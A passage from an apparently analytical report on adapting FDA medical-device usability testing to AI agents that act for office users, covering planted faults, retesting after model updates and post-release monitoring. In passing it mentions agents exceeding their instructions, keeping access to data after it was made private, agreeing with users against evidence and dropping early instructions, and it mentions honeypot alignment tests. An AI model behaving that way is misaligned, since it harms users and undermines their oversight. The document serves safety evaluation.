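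When testers plant the wrong drawing in all 15 sessions, each manager has a 50% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one manager misses it is 1 − 0.5^15, or 99.997%, and testers can expect to see seven or eight misses. Even if only one manager in ten would miss the error, testers would have a 79% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

A test with a planted fault doesn't measure how often the agent makes that error by itself. To estimate how often the error will occur and go unnoticed, the developer has to measure the agent's error rate separately and multiply it by the share of users who miss the planted fault. The estimate will be rough. If 7 of 15 managers miss the planted drawing, the true share who would miss it could be anywhere from 21% to 73%. Even if the developer knew that the agent errs in exactly 2% of runs, the rate of unnoticed errors could be anywhere from 0.4%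 to 1.5%.

The share that testers observe may also be too low. More than a third of the managers' tasks in the protocol contain a fault, while in the office a wrong drawing would turn up once in 50 runs. People who have just caught one error will probably look harder for the next. Testers can check for this by varying the order of the tasks and comparing managers who get the wrong drawing first with those who get it last, though with groups this small they could detect only a large difference.

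The developer can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and may choose ones that are unusually easy to see. Copying faults from the agent's logs can make them more realistic. The developer still has to rely on the ordinary tasks with the live agent to find errors nobody has imagined.

### When the agent behaves differently each time

A live agent, unlike a pump, can behave differently from one test participant to the next. Fifteen managers can type the same sentence and get different plans, so one who finishes without trouble may just have had an easy run. The FDA's guidance doesn't address this kind of variation, so the approach here is inferred from device practice.

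The developer should keep the agent's model version, instructions, tools and settings the same throughout the test. Otherwise, the first and last participants may be testing different products. Even with these fixed, the agent's responses will vary between runs. Scripting every response would remove this variation, but the test would no longer evaluate the final design. The protocol therefore uses scripts for the planted faults and the live agent for everything else.

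To measure variation in the agent, the developer can take the 15 requests that managers typed about Thursday's meeting and run each one 200 times in the sandbox, without participants. If the agent never proposes a cancellation in those 3,000 runs, its average rate of doing so for these requests is probably below 0.1%. The rate could be higher for a manager who words the request differently.

Having the same participants repeat a task doesn't help a test capture differences between users. Suppose one manager in 20 believes that closing the app stops the agent. A manager who believes this will probably believe it on every run, so a test with 15 managers has a 54% chance of including at least one who does, whether each manager does the task once or five times. The developer has to recruit more managers to raise that chance.

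### What developers publish

Developers publish system cards for many new models, describing each model's abilities and risks and how they were tested. The alignment evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly use honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. OpenAI later added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, a user test in which 15 people make no errors does not establish that people will use the agent without error in other settings.

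Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, since succeeded by version 5.2, reports on the models' hacking abilities and on outside testing by the research organisation METR. Such evaluations can help a developer estimate how often an agent will make an error or exceed its instructions, but they can't establish whether a manager would notice when it does, or whether she knows what the agent can open on her shared drive.

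Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command planted in Claude Code's permission prompts comes closer to a summative evaluation. It had 1,053 testers, enough to measure a rate, which a test with 15 people can't do. Of those testers, 13.6% refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the experiment covered only one critical task.

The refusal rate also doesn't explain why the other 910 testers approved. Some may not have read the command, some may have read it without recognising the danger, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. A device maker would have to find out which, because failing to read the prompt needs a different remedy from failing to understand it, and an approval caused only by the test conditions may need none.

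## Retesting when the agent or its users change

A summative evaluation applies only to the version tested, and agents change often. In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans started in auto mode, where an automatic check lets most actions through. By late October, Anthropic was preparing to extend that default to most Claude apps. Users who could correctly tell testers in March when Claude Code would ask for permission would have needed a different answer for those new sessions by the end of August.

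A change of model is harder to notice because every screen can stay the same. Suppose an outside supplier replaces the model behind the architecture practice's agent over a weekend. On Monday the manager types the same sort of request as before, but the agent may interpret it differently, ask fewer questions or write a more confident report. Nothing on the screen gives her a reason to supervise the agent differently.

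### How the FDA treats a modified device

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks makers who modify a device to analyse every part they modified, every part the modification affected, and every user interaction it affected "either directly or indirectly". If they find an unacceptable risk, they test again, but they can limit the test to the affected tasks. Research Collective lists no change to this part of the guidance in the August 2026 revision.

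The flowchart that sorts submissions into three categories has four decision points, which the FDA explained at its July town hall:

- **A.** Does the submission modify a device that the FDA has already authorised? If so, the maker goes to B. If the device is new, it goes straight to C.
- **B.** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a short summary.
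- **C.** Does the change introduce critical tasks or affect existing ones? If not, it is in Category 2, and the maker explains why it is sending no test data.
- **D.** Do the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls call for test data? If not, the submission stays in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3, and the maker sends a full report with a validation test.

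In one of the FDA's examples, software that detects lesions in the gut gets an improved detection algorithm but keeps the same interface, so the change falls into Category 1. An implantable pump with a larger reservoir falls into Category 2 because its labelling and software change but the physician's critical tasks do not.

A maker may be able to send the FDA a rationale instead of new test data, even if its change affects critical tasks, when there is "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective" (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*).

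The categories govern only submissions to the FDA, and developers of agents don't submit anything to the FDA. Using the same questions to decide when to retest an agent therefore extends device practice.

### Three changes to the office agent

| Decision point | New model | New payment tool | Default that asks less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Existing product? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. Interface or use affected? | Yes, if cards, questions or reports change | Yes | Yes |
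| C. Critical tasks affected? | Sandbox runs can show which | Yes, and there are new ones | Yes: approving and monitoring |
| D. New user test? | If users now see something different | Yes | Yes, unless there is evidence that users know what the agent will do unasked |

On the FDA's definition, a new model can change an agent's user interface even if every button stays the same. The definition includes the logic of the device's operation, which the FDA describes as covering "how, when, and in what form" users get information. An agent's model determines which steps the agent takes, what text appears on the card, when the agent asks a question and how it reports the result. A new model therefore may not belong in Category 1 with the improved lesion detector, whose algorithm affects only how well the software finds lesions.

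The developer can look for such changes by repeating the 3,000 sandbox runs from the summative evaluation and comparing the two models' plans, questions and reports. If only the agent's error rate has changed, the developer can recalculate the risk without recruiting anyone. If users would see something different, the earlier results may no longer describe how they respond, so the developer should retest the affected tasks.

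The old model attached the wrong drawing in 2% of runs and half the managers missed it, so the builder received it in 1% of runs. The new model might make the error half as often but write more assured reports. Using the old miss rate, the developer would expect 0.5% of runs to end with an unnoticed error (0.01 × 0.5). If the new reports led 80% of managers to miss it, the figure would be 0.8%. Most of the expected improvement would be lost, and the developer could not detect this from sandbox runs alone.

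A new payment tool calls for a retest because it creates critical tasks that nobody has tested. An administrator must connect a bank account and set a limit, and a manager must check the payee and the amount. Similarly, the law firm Sidley (2017) explains that FDA guidance on changes to cleared medical devices calls for a new submission, in most cases, when a risk assessment finds new risks or significant changes to existing ones.

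The tool also affects tasks that seem unchanged. "Sort out the builder's invoice" could previously lead to an email or a filed document, and can now also lead to a payment. The agent has seven consequential actions instead of six, so the risk analysis has to cover eight more combinations of user task and action, and six more pairs of actions. One of those pairs is emailing an outsider and paying one, so the agent could promise a supplier money and send it in a single run.

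Both user groups therefore need a new test that includes stating the task, approving a payment and stopping a run after a payment has started. Managers need to repeat the test of restoring deleted drawings only if the new screens affect it.

Suppose the developer stops showing a card before every outside message and has an automatic check hold back only the risky ones. This weakens an existing risk control, which triggers a retest. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did. Objective evidence of this kind about the check could justify the change, but it doesn't show whether managers know that routine messages now go out unread.

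When an agent changes, existing customers may be more at risk of use errors than new ones. The FDA warns that these errors are more likely when a device defies expectations people formed on similar products, for example when an electronic dial turns the opposite way from earlier mechanical dials. A manager who has seen a card before every outside message for six months has learned to expect one. The developer should therefore test existing and new customers as separate groups and ask each when the agent can send an email they haven't read. Existing customers should see the notice of the change as they would in their own office, and answer the question some days later.

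Fewer prompts also make approval harder to test. Cursor, whose code editor has a similar mode, reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user. At that rate, if 15 participants had one chat each, there would be about a one-in-three chance (0.93^15) that none of them saw a prompt, so testers would have to plant one.

### Planning for changes in advance

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices also update their software often, and the FDA has a procedure for this, set out in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can then make them without a new application for each one, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The change control plan covers the intended modifications,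 the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

The office agent's developer could write a similar plan for new models:

- **Modification:** a later version of the same supplier's model replaces the current one, while the tools, permissions and screen layouts stay the same.
- **Method:** the developer repeats the sandbox runs before release. If the new model asks first less often, or leaves out recipients or file names that the old one showed, managers repeat the affected critical tasks.
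- **Impact:** the model influences how users state a task, review a plan and check a result. It cannot alter the folder picker, the expiry of permissions or the stop button, because ordinary software controls them.

The plan is useful because the developer sets the triggers before it has a launch date to meet. It also shows the value of controls outside the model, which a new model is less likely to disturb. But the plan would work only if the developer could keep the old model running until the checks were complete, which would be impossible if the supplier replaced models without notice.

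The device procedure is a better precedent for a routine model update than for adding a payment tool, which introduces critical tasks that the original test didn't include. The FDA also reviews a device maker's plan before authorising the product, whereas an agent's developer could drop its own plan the first time it delayed a release.

### How supervision changes with experience

Users change how they supervise an agent even when the developer leaves it the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced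 users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

That explanation is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users stopped in time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

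The figures also don't follow a fixed group of people from their first session to their 750th. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing from the start to use automatic approval. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people finding a setting they had always wanted.

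A separate measure suggests that better models are not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each model release if capability alone were responsible. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so a test with typical users could have missed this change.

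Office managers may not change how they supervise an agent in the same way programmers do. Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a manager can't test an apology to a client before sending it. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Still, the managers in the summative evaluation were using the agent for the first time, and the developer can't assume they would supervise it the same way three months later.

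### What a one-hour session cannot show

According to a later Anthropic analysis, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A one-hour test would cover 5% of that time, and some errors take longer than an hour to develop.

An agent can keep its access to data after the reason for that access has ended. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The office agent's permissions end with the job, which should prevent most such problems. However, if the administrator sets up invoice reminders as a monthly job, the job never ends, so the agent keeps its permission. She may leave the firm, and her successor may never open the settings page.

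Old permissions can also take effect again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but Anthropic notes that they apply again once the user switches modes. Someone who leaves auto mode before a delicate job, expecting to approve each command, could find that a months-old rule lets commands run with no prompt and no automatic check. Testers would miss this error if they gave every participant a new account.

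People can supervise a system less closely when it works well. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Driving differs from office work, and one crash can't establish how often people become inattentive. But it shows that someone can ignore repeated warnings after a system has worked well for months, a history that first-time participants don't have.

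The agent's behaviour can also change over time. In another case, customers of an office vending business spent three weeks persuading the Claude agent that ran it to cut prices and give away stock, until the business failed.

Testers can recreate part of this history by giving participants accounts with old permissions, recurring jobs and a former colleague's settings, then asking them what the agent can currently do. To study how attention fades, testers need to return to the same people after weeks of use. The FDA allows medical devices to be tested in actual use when simulation is inadequate, as with a home dialysis machine, but only after simulated testing. It also warns against relying solely on what people report about their use at home.

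The office agent's developer could ask customers for permission to plant a fault at some point over three months. The card would show an unwanted message, but pressing the button would send nothing. Anthropic took the same precaution in its experiment, where the dangerous command never ran, even when someone approved it.

### What to record after release

Monitoring can show the developer what happens between tests, provided the records cover the user's situation as well as the agent's actions. For the cancelled meeting, a useful record might look like this:

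| What to record | Invented entry | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in force, with their date and purpose | Sending allowed six weeks ago, for a newsletter | Whether the permission had outlived its purpose |
| What the user was shown, and on which device | No preview; "Done" appeared on her phone afterwards | Whether she could have known what would happen |
| When she could intervene | Four seconds between the plan and the email, with the app closed | Whether she had a real chance to stop it |
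| Model version and default settings | New model since Monday | Whether a recent change contributed |
| Whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore it | No; two clients | How severe the harm was |

Public incident records seldom contain this information. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two databases they used records the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether the agent had to stop for approval, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, or who was harmed. Most entries rely on press reports, and a journalist can describe a deleted database without knowing which permission was in effect or what was on the user's screen.

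Model suppliers can't always provide the missing information. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests from its business customers' agents into complete sessions, or see human reviews that took place later in those customers' own systems. Privacy rules also prevented its staff from reading the activity, so it used a model to classify it, and the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The office agent's developer can collect more because it controls the screens, the permissions and the stop button. It can record that a card appeared for four seconds without keeping the private message on it, although investigators would then know less about what the manager read.

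Recording what users asked for also helps separate unwanted actions from harmful requests. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring both the harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contained only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, so these are not rates for ordinary use. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

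Since logs can't show what a user believed, the developer can also ask a small sample of customers the same knowledge questions every few months and compare their answers with their current settings. The developer should decide beforehand which findings will trigger a retest, such as more attempts to stop the agent by closing the app, or managers spending less time on cards that list outside recipients.

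When a device maker changes a product because of a known use problem, the FDA recommends an extra step in the new test. After the usual tasks, testers explain the problem, show participants the old and new versions, and ask whether the change would prevent the error and whether it could cause another. Existing customers of the office agent would be especially useful participants because they can point out which of their habits the new version would disrupt.

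## How well these methods predict errors in real use

The device method assumes that the errors analysts predict and testers observe resemble the ones people make later. Evidence for that assumption has to answer three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others:

1. Do analysts predict the errors that users make?
2. Do tests reveal the errors that occur after release?
3. Does the whole process reduce harm?

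The office agent's developer could do well on the first question and badly on the second. Its risk table might list every mistake that 15 managers make in a test but omit the one that loses a client in the fourth month, after a manager has stopped reading the cards.

### Predicting errors from a list of tasks

In most structured methods of error prediction, an analyst breaks a task into steps and compares each step with a standard list of ways such steps go wrong. One of these methods, SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), sorts steps into types such as actions, checks and selections. For a check, the analyst asks whether the user could skip it, do only part of it, or check the wrong thing. For the office agent's card, the analyst would then consider a manager who reads the list of recipients carefully but never opens the attachment.

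Researchers score such predictions against the errors people go on to make. The hit rate is the share of actual errors that the analyst predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of possible errors nobody made that the analyst predicted. Suppose 40 errors are possible with the office agent and managers make 10 of them. An analyst who predicts 15 errors, including 8 of those 10, has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 23% (7 of 30). An analyst who lists all 40 has a perfect hit rate, but the list doesn't show the developer which errors to expect. One common score therefore averages the hit rate with one minus the false-alarm rate. The first analyst scores 0.78, and the one who listed everything scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

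In *Predicting pilot error* (2009), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues tested the Human Error Template (HET), a method they had developed to predict errors that cockpit design leads pilots to make. Analysts used HET or one of three other methods to predict pilots' errors during an approach and landing. HET gave the most accurate predictions. Pooling predictions from several analysts and methods gave better results than any of the other three methods alone, but not better than HET. Stanton and colleagues still recommend using several methods and analysts, which makes sense for a team that doesn't know which method will suit its product.

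The study supports the idea that analysts can predict some errors from a task description, although HET's own developers ran the comparison. Landing an aircraft is also a set procedure that trained people follow, whereas an AI agent may accept any request. Such an agent has no complete list of possible errors, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for predictions about it. The office agent's developer could calculate one only within a closed set, such as the 48 combinations of user task and agent action in its risk analysis.

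Predicting how often an error will happen is harder than predicting that it can happen. The human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART) starts with a basic failure probability for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions that make errors more likely. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, which applies a modified HEART to drug labels, describes a study in which Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two similar techniques against known error probabilities. The estimates correlated with the known probabilities, and the share that came within a factor of ten of the true value ranged from 60% to 87%, with an average of 72%. By that standard, an estimate that 1% of managers will overlook a deleted file counts as precise if the true figure is 0.1% or 10%. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten, which supports the FDA's preference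 for ranking use errors by severity.

Analysts also disagree with one another. The nearest measurement for agents comes from Mittal and colleagues, who had two researchers independently sort 95 Reddit posts into the 23 categories of delegation failure. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That counts as substantial agreement, but if each researcher put 10% of posts in a category, a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they agreed on only about 59% of the posts that at least one of them had put there. The researchers were also classifying failures that had already happened, using written definitions, so two analysts predicting the failures of an unreleased agent would probably agree less.

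### Whether a more realistic test finds more errors

Marcilly, Monkman and colleagues (2024), in *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity*, compared predicted use errors with observed ones and varied how realistic the test was. They tested a monitor that estimates an anaesthetised patient's pain from the heartbeat and displays it as a number from 0 to 100. Before testing, they searched incident reports, complaint files and usability studies of earlier versions, and interviewed users of similar devices. They predicted eight use errors, three of which could cause serious injury or death.

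Thirty doctors and nurses then went through five scenarios twice, with different but equivalent patient cases. In the realistic version, they acted as they would at work while a tester watched through one-way glass. In the simpler version, they looked at screenshots and told a tester in the same room what they would do. The researchers varied which version came first.

| | Simpler version | Realistic version |
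|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 12 | 12 |
| Moderate errors | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 14 |

Participants made five of the eight types of error that the analysis predicted, and no others. Four types appeared in both versions and the fifth only in the simpler one.

That is a good result for the risk analysis, but the test was unlikely to reveal errors the analysis had missed, because the researchers wrote their scenarios to provoke the eight predicted errors and scored participants against a list of acceptable responses. The three predicted types that never appeared may still occur in real use, since an error that none of 30 people makes could have a true rate of almost 10%.

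The cheaper test, which used screenshots, found as many severe errors as the expensive one with the live monitor, which is encouraging for an agent's developer. Marcilly and colleagues suggest that this was because the screenshots looked like the live monitor and the work was mainly interpreting a display. Reading an agent's plan is similar work, so a sketch of the card may be enough to show that managers misread the word "ready". A screenshot can't show whether they would notice the card during a site visit. The researchers also hesitate to generalise from so few people and errors.

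Both versions were tests that took about 70 minutes. The study shows that one kind of test can agree with another, but not whether either would match the errors made in a year of use in operating theatres. To find out, researchers would have to record the errors seen before a device's release, record those made with the same device in hospitals, and compare the two lists. Such studies seem to be rare for devices, and none appears to exist for general-purpose agents.

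### What recalls can and cannot show

Recalls seem to offer a quick way to judge these methods, because each recalled product got through whatever checks its maker ran. *Optimal Usability Test Procedure Generation for Medical Devices* (Shin and Lee, 2023) reports that the United States had 423 recalls related to interface errors between 2012 and 2015, covering 499 identified errors in interface software. The count probably comes from *User Interface Software Errors in Medical Devices* (2019), a study of US recall data. Shin and Lee give a rate of more than 140 recalls a year, which fits a period of about three years rather than four full calendar years.

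The figure shows that many faulty interfaces reach the market. It can't show whether testing works, because recall records don't include the number of comparable devices that caused no trouble. Suppose makers recall 20 of 1,000 tested devices and 10 of 200 untested ones. Tested devices account for twice as many recalls, but their recall rate is 2%, compared with 5% for untested devices. Even those rates could mislead, since makers are more likely to test complicated devices, which have more parts that can go wrong.

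A recall count also leaves out every error that a test caught before release, and it seldom shows why an error got through. The maker may have run no test, run one that missed the error, or seen the error and judged it acceptable, and each would call for a different improvement. Ronquillo and Zuckerman went further than most in examining software recalls from 2011 through 2015, because for some recalls they also looked up the type of submission the maker had sent to the FDA. But the submission type doesn't show what happened when users tried the product. These recalls also came before the FDA's 2016 guidance, so they can't show how well makers have done under it.

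Recording practices also make it harder to tell how well these methods predict errors. *Using the FDA MAUDE and Medical Device Recall Databases* (Liebel, Daugherty and colleagues, 2020) explains that companies usually start recalls voluntarily and that use errors can be recorded under vague causes such as "Other". One recall in that category involved people who cleared an infusion pump's alarm and went on using the faulty pump. MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events, has a label for problems with the use of a device, but staff have not applied it to every relevant report.

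Field reports are still useful for checking what kind of error to look for. When Liebel and colleagues analysed 65 MAUDE reports of use problems with infusion pumps, 39 (60%) involved entering a dose or flow rate. In one event, a nurse meant to set 25 micrograms an hour but set 25 millilitres, which delivered 250 micrograms. A pump maker whose test scenarios include no number entry is testing the wrong things. If the scenarios do include it and nobody makes a mistake, the maker can't learn from the reports whether the design is safe or the test was too small.

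### Whether the whole process reduces harm

No study seems to have compared injuries from devices developed with the full method against injuries from similar devices developed without it, which would provide direct evidence on harm. The closest evidence comes from studies of single design changes, usually conducted only in the laboratory.

*Reducing number entry errors*, a typical example, recommends that medical devices handle number entry consistently and block errors at once. It estimates that this would roughly halve the probability of a tenfold error, but acknowledges that nobody has data on how well this or any alternative works in actual use. The change might even backfire. Users could become more reckless because the device protects them, or a device that beeps at every mistake could make them anxious and more prone to error.

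The possible benefit is large, but its size is very uncertain. The paper cites an estimate that avoidable errors in programming one model of patient-controlled painkiller pump cause 65 to 667 deaths a year in the United States. Halving those errors might prevent anywhere from about 30 to more than 300 deaths a year. Because the starting figure is uncertain by a factor of ten, even a successful redesign would be hard to detect in national statistics.

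Agent developers are better placed to measure the effect of a redesign, because they can release two versions at once and keep logs of both. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 jobs send an outsider a message the manager didn't want, and a new card is expected to halve that rate. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 23,500 jobs with each card to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred firms that each ran 20 jobs a day would produce enough jobs for both cards in five working weeks. The trial would actually need more jobs, since jobs from the same manager resemble one another, and the developer would have to ask managers which messages they had not wanted. Both cards would also need to be safe enough to release. This argument is based on ordinary trial methods, and no agent developer appears to have published such a trial for use errors.

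### When the model does well and its users do not

The best evidence that testing an AI system by itself can mislead comes from medical advice. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The researchers assigned some participants a chatbot and let the others use any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The chatbot users did no better than the people without an assigned chatbot.

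Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated conversations did not predict the human participants' failures, which agrees with later comparisons of simulated and real customers in service-agent tasks. The models in the study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now outdated. But a model that gets 94.9% right on its own has little room to improve, so most of the 60-point gap must come from how people and models exchanged information.

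*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* attributes part of this problem to the "preformulation gap", the difference between what a patient first brings to a conversation and the orderly case description that a test supplies. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper also tests whether models do a comparable job, such as asking key questions first and correcting a patient's unsafe plan. A manager who tells an agent to "sort out Thursday's meeting" is also giving an incomplete description. An evaluation that supplied her full intentions would miss where the delegation went wrong.

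Users can also miss what they need in a reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients how urgently to seek care, describes a reply to a dizzy user that contained relevant medical information. The user needed to answer a question next, but it came at the very end, where a dizzy person could easily miss it. A grader checking for medical accuracy might pass that reply. An agent's report in an office could have the same problem if it correctly stated that the agent could not reach one of the clients, but only in the last line.

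Researchers can introduce errors through the format of a test. A 2026 study cited in *CARE-Bench* found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined that result with five leading models and 17 scenarios, comparing the original constrained format with messages written the way patients write. Changing only the required form of the answer could move a model from 0% to 100% on a single case. Much of the apparent difference arose when graders converted free text back into fixed categories, so the replication doesn't show that natural conversation solves the problem. For the office agent, this is a reason to ask managers open questions and keep their exact words. Answers to a multiple-choice question about when the agent sends email might reflect the choices offered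 as much as what the managers believe.

Expert ratings and users' ratings also can't stand in for each other. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by gathering background and drawing up a list of questions. The study randomly assigned 802 people in the United States through the Google Health app. Participants preferred the agent to the control, as did clinicians who didn't know which system they were judging, but the two groups' ratings were not significantly correlated. Neither kind of rating shows what people went on to do at the appointment.

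All these systems gave advice or helped people prepare. None acted for its user, so the size of the gap that Bean and colleagues measured doesn't apply to delegation. The gap could be smaller there, because an agent that knows the right action can take it without anyone misreading its advice. It could also be more harmful, because a patient can ignore a chatbot's advice, while a manager may learn what her agent assumed only after it has sent the email. As with these systems, a high success rate for an agent tested alone is weak evidence of how well people will do with it.

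### Which misunderstandings a test can find

Tests are likely to differ in how well they expose the mistaken beliefs that recur in failed delegations. Some beliefs become visible while the agent does its ordinary work. Others have no visible effect until something goes wrong, so testers have to ask participants about them or cause a fault deliberately. A third group appears only after months of use, or in people with a history that new participants lack. No study has tested this whole classification by comparing the misunderstandings found before an agent's release with those found afterwards. The last column therefore reports only whether a study has found the belief, or behaviour consistent with it, under similar conditions.

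| Mistaken belief | What should reveal it | Reason | Evidence for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request covers only the steps I had in mind | Ordinary test | The agent takes the extra step in front of the participant | Eight of 20 students had not expected OpenClaw to save a file |
| The agent will show me a message before sending it | Ordinary test with a pause for a prediction | Sending is common, so every participant reaches that point | Partial: all 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, but only afterwards |
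| The agent can reach only what this task needs | Knowledge task | Extra access changes nothing on the screen | Inference |
| The agent's report is accurate | Planted fault | Someone who checked a true report and someone who didn't get the same result | Tests with flawed output and altered permission prompts show that people miss faults |
| I can stop it from wherever I am | Planted fault | Nobody stops an agent that is doing well | Inference |
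| Someone can undo whatever it does | Knowledge task, then an attempt to restore a file | Nobody looks for a backup before a loss | Inference |
| The software enforces a limit I typed | Knowledge task and a planted breach | While the model obeys, an instruction looks like a real control | Inference |
| A limit that held on small jobs will hold on large ones | Use after release | Test jobs are short and test accounts are small | Inference, consistent with Summer Yue's inbox |
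| The access I gave for one job has ended | Use after release | The belief becomes false only with time or a change of staff | Inference, consistent with several incidents |
| It has worked for months, so I can check less | Use after release | A new participant has no months of success to rely on | Partial: Anthropic compared new and experienced users, but did not follow the same people |
| It still asks when it used to | Use after an update | A new participant has no old habit to mislead them | Inference from the FDA's warning about familiar devices |

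The first two rankings hold only if the test includes tasks that can expose the error. A session of searches and summaries would not show that a manager expects to preview her email before the agent sends it. An ordinary test also works better for an agent's common actions than for its rare ones, because participants must see an action before it can surprise them.

Testers now have to plant faults in agents' reports to see whether users notice them, because agents have become more reliable. Magentic-UI got the aquarium task wrong so often that testers could watch people miss errors without planting any. With a more reliable agent, the same session would usually contain no errors. As models improve, ordinary testing therefore reveals fewer misunderstandings, although users may still hold them.

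A planted fault and a knowledge task can also produce different results for the same person. A manager who correctly tells a tester that closing the app leaves the agent running may still close it in a hurry when the agent starts writing to the wrong clients. Another who doesn't know what closing the app does may avoid this use error by luck, pressing the stop button because it is in front of her. For critical tasks such as stopping the agent, the developer should use both methods and review the design if a participant fails either one.

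Testers could find some beliefs in the last group at an earlier stage if they used large accounts with old permissions still switched on. Months of success are harder to imitate. Testers can tell a participant that the agent has worked well since spring, but the participant hasn't learned from experience that the cards are nearly always right.

Waiting for customers to complain would miss many of these errors. Mittal and colleagues found that people reported more experience of the failures they rated easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Fifteen of 17 people said an agent had agreed with them against the evidence, which they could see in its replies. Only 1 of 14 said an agent had exposed private information, which can happen without any sign on the user's screen. Privacy exposures may be rarer or just harder to discover, and a survey can't show which.

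These rankings will become outdated as agents change. In the Reddit posts, the share of failures involving wasted resources or stopping at the wrong time rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month between January 2025 and June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people were handing over larger jobs as models got better at following instructions. Larger jobs take longer, which leaves more time for an early instruction to drop out of the agent's working text. The office agent's developer needs to test for this before it happens to a client's files. Now that Yue's case is public, the developer can run a clean-up job long enough to force the agent to condense its conversation. Before the test, it can ask managers to predict which of their instructions the agent will still be following at the end.
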